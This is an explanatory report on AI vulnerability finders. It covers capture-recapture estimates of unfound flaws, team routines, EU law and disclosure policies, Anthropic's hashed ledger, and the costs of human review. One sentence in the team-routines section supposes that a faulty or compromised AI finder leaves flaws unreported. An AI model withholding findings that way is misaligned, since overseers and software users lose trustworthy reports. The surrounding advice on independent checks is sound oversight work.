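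Models sometimes disagree. Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Bugs Are Learning a Hard Truth* describes how Kat Traxler of the security firm Vectra had Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 examine the same suspicious places in popular software. Gemini often concluded that an attack was unlikely, while Claude kept proposing other routes, many of them wrong. Traxler had to decide which to pursue. But a static analyser had chosen the places, so using two models could not reveal flaws elsewhere in the software.

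Adding a tool that works differently seems to help more than adding a similar one. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a language model found three of four known flaws in WordPress plugins, while the static analyser Semgrep, using its free rules, found none, though four flaws are too few to rank the tools. Snyk's analyser found path traversals that the language model missed. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared 11 tools and recommends combining AI agents with conventional program analysis.

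None of these studies had people search the same code as the AI systems, so the view that people are better at finding flaws in business rules still rests mainly on practitioners' experience. A team therefore has to find out for itself how much its people add.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching another batch. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, describe how the security expert Dan Geer applied this method to software about a decade ago. Two finders search the same code separately, and the calculation is the same as the one for estimating how many false findings two reviewers both missed.

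Suppose the first finder reports 60 real flaws, the second reports 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first finder caught 30 of the second's 50 flaws, or 60%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the flaws, the first finder caught about 60% of those too, so its 60 flaws suggest 100 in total. In general,

N = (n1 × n2) / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers found by each finder, m is the number found by both, and N is the estimated total. Together the finders found 80 different flaws (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 remain. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 85 to 115. Smaller counts give much rougher answers. With six flaws, five flaws and three in common, the estimate is ten, but with one fewer in common it is 15.

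Errors in counting can also distort the estimate. Both lists should contain only confirmed flaws, because a false finding on one list usually has no match on the other and so inflates the estimated total. Someone has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) found inconsistent use of the standard flaw categories, so that person should compare the flaws' causes and locations in the code, not their category labels.

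The code mustn't change between the searches either. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which one team leaves the flaws it finds unfixed until another team has searched, which would be reckless with a serious flaw. Both finders can more safely search a frozen copy while developers fix the real program. Even then, the estimate soon becomes outdated if developers add new flaws quickly.

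Aggarwal and Singh also give a formula for estimating the total number of flaws when a finder fixes what it finds and then searches again with equal effort: N = n1² / (n1 − n2). If the searches find 80 and then 60 flaws, the estimate is 320. To illustrate their argument that software is full of flaws, they use invented figures for an AI system, 800 and then 720, which give an estimate of 8,000. But the formula is too unstable to use when the two counts are close. If the second search had found 760 flaws instead of 720, the estimate would have doubled to 16,000.

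*STADS* (2018), a study of fuzzing, shows how to estimate whether more searching with the same tool is worthwhile, using the share of results that have turned up only once. In the Snyk experiment, the 161 unlisted findings appeared 355 times in total, and 80 of them appeared only once. About 23% (80/355) of such findings in another round would therefore be new, though not necessarily real flaws. When that share is close to zero, the tool has found nearly everything it can detect, but the program may still contain flaws that the tool can't detect.

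### Why similar finders make the total look too small

The overlap formula assumes that the finders' misses are unrelated, whether the finders are two reviewers or two models. Two similar models break this assumption because they tend to find the same easy flaws.

Suppose a program has 400 flaws, of which 100 are easy for AI to find and 300 are hard. The main AI finder catches 80% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 110. The table shows what the team would learn, on average, from adding a similar model or a less capable method that catches 20% of each group.

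| | Similar model | Unlike method |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by the added finder | 110 | 80 |
| Found by both | 67 | 22 |
| New flaws for the team | 43 | 58 |
| Estimated total (true total 400) | 181 | 400 |

With the similar model, the team finds 153 flaws and estimates that only 28 remain, when 247 actually remain. The dissimilar method finds fewer flaws overall but more new ones, and its estimate is correct because it detects both groups of flaws equally well. If neither finder can detect any flaws in a group, such as mistakes in undocumented business rules, the formula leaves that group out.

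People and tools find some types of flaw more easily than others. If the added finder looks mainly for flaws the AI misses, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. A team should therefore count each type of flaw separately where it has enough of them, and should treat an estimate from two similar models as a minimum.

The two searches also have to stay separate. *Trusting the Tool* describes many systems in which a language model sorts a static analyser's alarms. These systems can remove most false alarms, but they can also suppress real vulnerabilities. Because the model reviews only what the analyser flagged, the two tools together count as one finder.

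### Four routines for a team

The easiest routine is to record who or what found each flaw. A useful entry names the person or the tool, the exact model, the starting point of the search and the number of runs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends also recording review time and the cost of failed runs. The team should list every person and tool that found the flaw, because if the tracker only closes later reports as duplicates, the team can't tell which finders found the same flaw. Public records can't replace this log, because few of them name the AI system that found a flaw.

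A team should also have people or a different kind of tool search a sample of its code. Part of the sample should be random, so that the results apply to the rest of the code, and part should come from the places where a flaw would do the most harm. A faulty or compromised AI finder could leave flaws unreported, and an independent search is one of the few ways to notice. Time that staff already spend searching before they read the AI's findings can count towards this search.

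Once a year, the team should work for a week without its main AI system or anything else that relies on the same supplier, including tools that summarise reports or write patches. People can use the fallback model, and the team should end the exercise early if attackers start exploiting a flaw it is handling. The first exercise can be announced in advance, but later ones should start without warning, as the suspension of Fable 5 did.

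A one-week rehearsal is shorter than that suspension, so the team has to project the result. Suppose it normally judges 40 reports a week and manages 20 during the rehearsal. After 18 days it would be about 51 reports behind. If it could then judge ten extra reports a week, it would need about five weeks to catch up.

Finally, the team should reserve time for searches that the AI didn't suggest. Good starting points include past incidents, customer complaints, unwritten business rules and code that the AI has repeatedly reported as clean. When someone finds a flaw this way, the team should run the AI several times on the file that contains it. If the AI now finds the flaw, it probably hadn't searched there thoroughly enough, and more runs may solve the problem. If it still misses the flaw, the team has discovered a blind spot and should have people check similar code elsewhere.

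The costs below are for a team of ten with 400 confirmed findings a year, at about $72 an hour. The rehearsal figure is based on people getting half as much done that week and needing 40 hours to prepare. The limits are starting points, and a team with more dangerous software should set stricter ones.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Result that shows unsafe dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Record every finder | 33 hours, $2,400 | One system alone found more than half of the serious flaws, and the team has no tested fallback |
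| Test the fallback on confirmed flaws | 40 hours, $2,900, plus computing | It finds fewer than half of the serious flaws that only the main system had found |
| Search a sample with an unlike method | 320 hours, $23,000 | It finds a critical flaw that the AI misses in repeated runs, or the estimate suggests that more than a third of all flaws remain unfound |
| Work a week without the main system | 240 hours, $17,300 | A report of serious harm misses its deadline, or the team would need more than a month to recover from an 18-day outage |
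| Search where the AI didn't suggest | 160 hours, $11,500 | The AI misses a serious flaw even when given the right file, or the team skips these searches for two quarters |

Together these take about 793 hours, or half of one person's working year. A small project can start with the records and one frozen copy of its riskiest component, searched separately by the AI and by someone who knows the code. If the fallback or the rehearsal fails, the team needs another supplier or a model it can run itself. If the independent searches keep finding serious flaws that the AI misses, the team should spend more on people and different tools before it pays for another AI system.

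## Assigning responsibility and paying for the human work

Suppose an AI company scans an open-source image library and its model flags a serious flaw. An outside firm checks the finding and wrongly dismisses it. A year later, attackers exploit the flaw in a photo app that includes the library. Users could blame the AI company, the reviewing firm, the library's maintainer or the app's seller. The seller never saw the finding, but in the EU it has the clearest legal duties.

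The reviewing firm made the mistake, but it is accountable mainly to the AI company that hired it, under the terms of their contract. The maintainer can hardly be held responsible for a report they never received.

### What EU law asks of sellers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. It puts most of its duties on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets a product under their own name, even if the product is free. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, they must send a warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of such a flaw, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. In December 2025 the Commission specified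 when national authorities may delay passing these reports to one another, but it did not change the manufacturers' deadlines.

If the seller of the photo app gets reliable evidence of an attack at nine on Monday morning, it has to send the warning by nine on Tuesday and the full notification by nine on Thursday. It must also tell affected users. An AI finder's report wouldn't trigger these deadlines, because the duty covers only flaws that a malicious actor has already exploited. Somebody still has to decide when the evidence of exploitation is reliable. In *CRA reporting obligations*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to settle who makes that decision, since a customer's complaint or a press article can trigger the deadlines too.

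The remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to the industry group SAFECode. Manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities effectively throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. A manufacturer that identifies a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainer and deal with it in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the code. It must also give users a way to contact it that doesn't rely only on automated tools such as chatbots.

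It's unclear when a company running an AI finder has "identified" a flaw. An unread list of 3,000 candidates probably doesn't count as 3,000 identified vulnerabilities, because many may be false. But if only checked findings count, a company could avoid the duty by not checking. A regulator who suspects this should ask how long the candidates rated high or critical have gone unchecked, and why.

Open-source stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. It must document a security policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities well, and it must cooperate with the authorities. It has to report exploited flaws only to the extent that it helps develop the software. An unpaid individual who publishes code outside any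 commercial activity seems to be neither a manufacturer nor a steward.

The regulation places no similar duty on an AI company that finds a flaw in other people's software. Anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national authority or ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, without taking on additional obligations. The AI company in the example would have to report the flaw to the maintainer only if it sold a product containing the faulty library, which would make it a manufacturer. Even then, the duty would apply only once the company had identified the flaw, and it could argue that its reviewers had found none.

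### Does the AI Act require a person to check?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended to July 2026. A provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. These rules take effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

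AI finders probably fall outside the rules for high-risk systems. A system can become high-risk by serving as a safety component, for example in critical infrastructure. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* states that components used solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. A 2026 EU amendment also ties a "safety function" to protecting the health and safety of people or property. An AI finder that reads source code before a product ships isn't normally a component of that product.

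Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, however, describes a Commission document under which AI security components built into internet-connected devices were expected to be high-risk. That could affect a company that puts an AI security system inside a medical device, but it doesn't cover a scanner the company runs on its own code.

Even if Article 14 of the EU AI Act applied to vulnerability work, it would mostly regulate how providers design a system, and wouldn't establish that a reviewer had opened the finding she approved. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, apart from some uses in policing and border control. A regulator who wanted to guarantee human judgement could apply the same rule to dismissals of potentially severe findings.

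Bodies that issue CVE records have duties under the CVE Program's rules, such as responding to some critical flaws within 72 hours. They must still judge whether a flaw deserves a record. A fix can also appear without any record. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some have shipped a fix without one, so users may not realise they need the update.

### The AI companies' own policies

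For flaws that nobody is exploiting yet, the finder's policy largely decides when the public learns about them. Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws drops to 30 days in January 2027. From then, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, and to publish when the deadline expires. A maintainer who returns from three weeks' holiday could have nine days left. Curl's summer pause lasted 33 days, so under this policy the deadline for a serious flaw reported on the first day would have expired before the project reopened, unless Anthropic had granted an exception.

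Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy won't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from the OSS Scanner. This protects maintainers from a deadline on a report that may be wrong. It also means Anthropic's commitment to human review doesn't apply to the reports that need it most.

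Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes details after 90 days whether or not a fix exists. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Unlike Anthropic, it doesn't vary the deadline with severity, because it thinks a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI set no default deadline but reserved the right to publish. Maintainers would welcome the extra time, but this policy also lets a serious flaw stay unfixed without anyone having to explain why.

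| Rule or policy | What it requires | Must a person judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Notice of exploited flaws within 24 and 72 hours | No. The rule concerns the notice, though someone has to assess the evidence |
| Cyber Resilience Act, handling (from December 2027) | Effective handling, reports to component maintainers, shared fixes | No, although users must have a contact route beyond automated tools |
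| Cyber Resilience Act, stewards | A documented security policy and cooperation with authorities | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can oversee and override | A person must be able to, but the article probably doesn't cover AI finders |
| CVE rules | A response to some critical flaws within 72 hours | The issuing body must decide, but the deadline covers only the response |
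| Anthropic's policy | Human-reviewed reports at a pace the maintainer can sustain | "Generally", and not for OSS Scanner findings |
| OpenAI's policy | Validation, and private disclosure first | The announcement doesn't specify a person |

None of these rules clearly makes anyone answer for a finding that a reviewer wrongly dismissed before the maintainer heard of it.

### What Anthropic's sealed ledger can prove

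Anthropic's public ledger lets outsiders check some of the company's claims about flaws that are still secret. It uses a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing one letter changes the string completely, and nobody can practically work out the document from the string or write a second document that produces the same string. Anthropic can therefore publish the string now and the document later, and anyone can confirm that the document hasn't changed.

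Anthropic (2026) seals a document for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The document names the project, the exact version of the code and the location of the flaw. It also describes the flaw, lists the steps to reproduce it, and gives the severity ratings from Claude and, if available, the outside firm. It includes only a hash of the proof-of-concept file, not the file itself.

Anthropic reveals the finding in stages. Before it tells the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Once it has sent the report, the ledger also shows the severity ratings and the discovery date. When the disclosure period ends, the project's name and the type of flaw appear, and outsiders can download the document and check its hash against the one in the ledger. If the outside firm has changed its severity rating in the meantime, the new rating appears beside the sealed one. This makes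 it hard for Anthropic to rewrite a finding, for example to hide that Claude had rated a trivial bug critical.

The ledger is weaker evidence of when Anthropic knew about a flaw. The "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or first published the hash. To prove that a hash existed in July, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger saved in July. A public archive or a regulator could save a copy every week at almost no cost.

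Anthropic also decides when to reveal a finding. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity pointed out in June that ten findings were past the company's 90-day deadline and still secret. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days on overdue high- and critical-severity bugs. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only a hash and a date, so they can't tell whether the withdrawal was justified.

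On 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries and Claude had produced 37,966 candidates, so at least 30,617 candidates had no entry. Most confirmed flaws are missing too. After subtracting the findings already reported, the duplicates and the withdrawals, fewer than 200 entries could be findings that Anthropic still plans to report, while 4,147 confirmed findings were waiting. A flaw's absence from the ledger therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was unaware of it. Garrity found that the ledger initially left out the one CVE record in the company's first Glasswing announcement, though the flaw is now on the dashboard.

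A matching hash proves that a severity rating existed, but not that a reviewer did her job by running the proof of concept or thinking about the threat model. Garrity also complains that the ledger omits the measurements behind each rating, so readers can't see why Claude rated a flaw so highly.

Anthropic could fix much of this by publishing a hash of every candidate on the day Claude produces it, and later a hash of each reviewer's verdict and evidence. The hashes would reveal nothing to attackers. In the photo app example, investigators could ask the company to disclose the entry for the dismissed finding and see who rejected it and what they had tried. Under the present system, that finding might have left no public trace.

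### What checking costs

In Contrast Security's example, each of the 3,560 findings cost about nine cents to produce and $36 to review. Contrast sells security products and may want a cheap scan to look expensive, but the half hour it allows for each review is, if anything, too short. At four hours each, the reviews would cost about $1 million instead of $128,000. Reviewing only the 1,000 findings rated high would take 500 hours and cost $36,000 at Contrast's pace, but this relies on the AI having rated the other 2,560 correctly.

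Reviewing Anthropic's 31,590 unreviewed candidates would take 126,360 hours at an assumed four hours each. That is about 70 person-years at 1,800 hours a year, or 79 at 1,600. At Contrast's implied rate of $72 an hour, the work would cost roughly $9.1 million, or between $4.5 million and $18.2 million if each review takes two to eight hours. Specialist firms may well charge more than $72 an hour, but leaving out duplicates and candidates already sent to maintainers would lower the total.

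The queue was also growing by about 64 candidates a day. Stopping that growth would take another 58 full-time reviewers, at about $6.7 million a year. This is affordable for a company that offered its partners up to $100 million in free credits for using the model, although credits cost a supplier less than their list price. A shortage of trained reviewers may be a bigger constraint than money.

These sums don't include maintainers' time. At four hours each, the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to projects would take 12,900 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. That time is worth $930,000 at the same rate, and much of it is unpaid. To use the OSS Scanner, a project also has to supply a configuration file and an isolated test environment. Even so, Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) relays a count of 116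 applications by the time of the announcement, so some maintainers evidently prefer unchecked findings to waiting.

### Money committed so far

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers check reports and fix flaws. The money comes from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two open-source security organisations, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage it. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) calls such commitments "a genuine start" but recommends that AI companies build lasting support for maintainers and publish more data on the cost and results of their searches.

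At $72 an hour, the $12.5 million in grants would pay for about 174,000 hours of work, enough to clear Anthropic's queue once but not to keep up with it for long. Splitting the money equally among the 680 projects that Anthropic has sent findings to would give each about $18,400, or 255 hours. OpenSSL needs an estimated 800 to 3,200 hours a year to judge its reports. The grants are large enough to matter to a few dozen important projects, but too small to pay for checking reports across open source.

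Infobae reports that Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund keeps the OSS Scanner free. Free scanning produces more findings, but maintainers still have to check them. The consultancy Security Arsenal refers to a $35 million open-source fund, apparently also Anthropic's, and suggests that it might pay for audits or support for maintainers. There is no published split of that money between scanning, reviewing and fixing, so it is not known how much would pay for human judgement.

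Funding for open source is also very uneven. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a paper written for the ACM, a computing society. The Linux Foundation brought in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation $2.4 million, although those totals don't show how much either spends on security. Apache's income that year would pay for about a quarter of the work in Anthropic's queue. Most companies that use open source pay nothing towards it, even though, by one estimate the paper cites, firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. In his October slides, Stenberg also complains that projects are understaffed and underfunded, and that companies still like their software free.

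### Who should decide and who should pay

| Proposal | Who decides what to check | Who pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that runs the finder pays for triage or supplies a patch | The company | The company | Its reviewers depend on it for work, and it can skip the check by sending findings directly |
| Finders agree a rate of reports with each project | The maintainer sets the pace, and the finder chooses which flaws go first | The maintainer, in time | Serious flaws wait, and each finder agrees its own rate |
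| A shared public body does the triage | The body | Taxpayers, or a levy on finders and sellers | It doesn't know each project's threat model, and its store of unfixed flaws attracts spies |
| Donors pay through funds such as Alpha-Omega | The fund's managers | AI and cloud companies, voluntarily | Famous projects get the money, and donors can stop |
| The law gives duties to firms that sell products containing open source | Each seller | Sellers, and through them their customers | Hundreds of sellers report the same flaw, and nobody pays the maintainer to read the reports |

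Making the finder pay for checking has the best effect on incentives. A company that spends only nine cents on a finding has little reason to hold back a weak one, but if it also has to spend $288 on four hours of checking, it will remove duplicates and choose its targets more carefully. Anthropic already pays for some triage and says it includes candidate patches where it has them, though a bad patch can take up more of a maintainer's time than it saves. A rule that finders must pay also can't bind attackers or thousands of independent users of the same models, so projects would still need their own limits on reports.

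An AI company that pays people to review its findings may want them to confirm those findings. It could reduce this problem by paying into a fund, letting someone else choose the reviewers, and having them paid the same whether they confirm or reject a finding. The people running the fund could test the reviewers by planting cases with known answers.

Agreeing on a pace for reports costs almost nothing and leaves the maintainer in control. Anthropic says it doesn't send large volumes to a project without first trying to agree on a pace, though the attempt may not produce an agreement. The arrangement works well with one finder, but if ten companies each agree to send five reports a month, the project receives 50. Projects need to set one limit for all finders, with an exception for flaws attackers are already exploiting.

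A public body could set such a limit on behalf of small projects. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments, software makers and infrastructure operators to coordinate disclosure and patching. In the EU, national incident-response teams already accept voluntary reports of any vulnerability, but they may handle mandatory reports first, and the law doesn't require them to reproduce a flaw or judge its severity. Turning them into a triage service would take many more specialists, perhaps 58 to keep up with Anthropic's finder alone.

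Governments also have a conflict of interest when they hold unfixed flaws, since some of their agencies would like to exploit them. A triage body should therefore be separate from any intelligence agency, hold each finding for as short a time as possible and let the maintainer overrule it on the threat model. It is most useful for abandoned software, where no maintainer is left to judge a report, and for disputes where a finder thinks a project has wrongly dismissed a serious flaw.

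One reader of Schneier's blog objected that AI is mostly clearing a backlog of flaws neglected for decades, and that little work will remain afterwards. Stenberg also thinks the surge will probably slow eventually, but he expects the workload to grow first. If they are right, a large permanent institution would be a mistake. Funding for three years, with renewal tied to the length of the queue, would limit that risk while still giving maintainers help during the surge.

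Sellers have the money, and from December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require them to report flaws in open-source components and share their fixes. This will help if the fixes are good. But if 200 sellers scan the same library with similar models, its maintainer could receive the same finding 200 times. Sellers could avoid this by jointly paying one team to check findings in the components they share. They could also pay maintainers for their time instead of sending them more reports.

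### A workable division

Each party should answer for the decisions it controls. The AI company should answer for how long findings wait in its queue, for duplicates it could have caught and for the date it publishes a flaw. The reviewing firm should answer for its verdicts, and its contract should require it to keep the evidence and recheck a sample of the findings it dismissed. A maintainer should give reasons for a public verdict but shouldn't have to work unpaid to meet someone else's deadline. The seller should answer to its customers for the whole product, whoever wrote the faulty part.

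Payment can follow the same division as responsibility. The finder should pay for removing duplicates, reproducing the flaw and giving it a first severity rating, unless a maintainer freely chooses to receive unchecked findings. Sellers should pay for the time maintainers spend on components that the sellers use. Donations and public money can then support projects that no seller will fund. The finder's payment is the easiest to introduce because it needs no new law or institution, and the companies concerned already have contracts with reviewers.

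Public buyers can also push sellers to assign responsibility and pay for human work. Article 5 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires EU member states to consider a manufacturer's ability to handle vulnerabilities when they buy products the Act covers. A buyer could ask who is authorised to dismiss a serious finding, how long the oldest unread finding has been waiting, what the latest results from planted cases were, and how much the seller paid last year to the maintainers whose code it sells.
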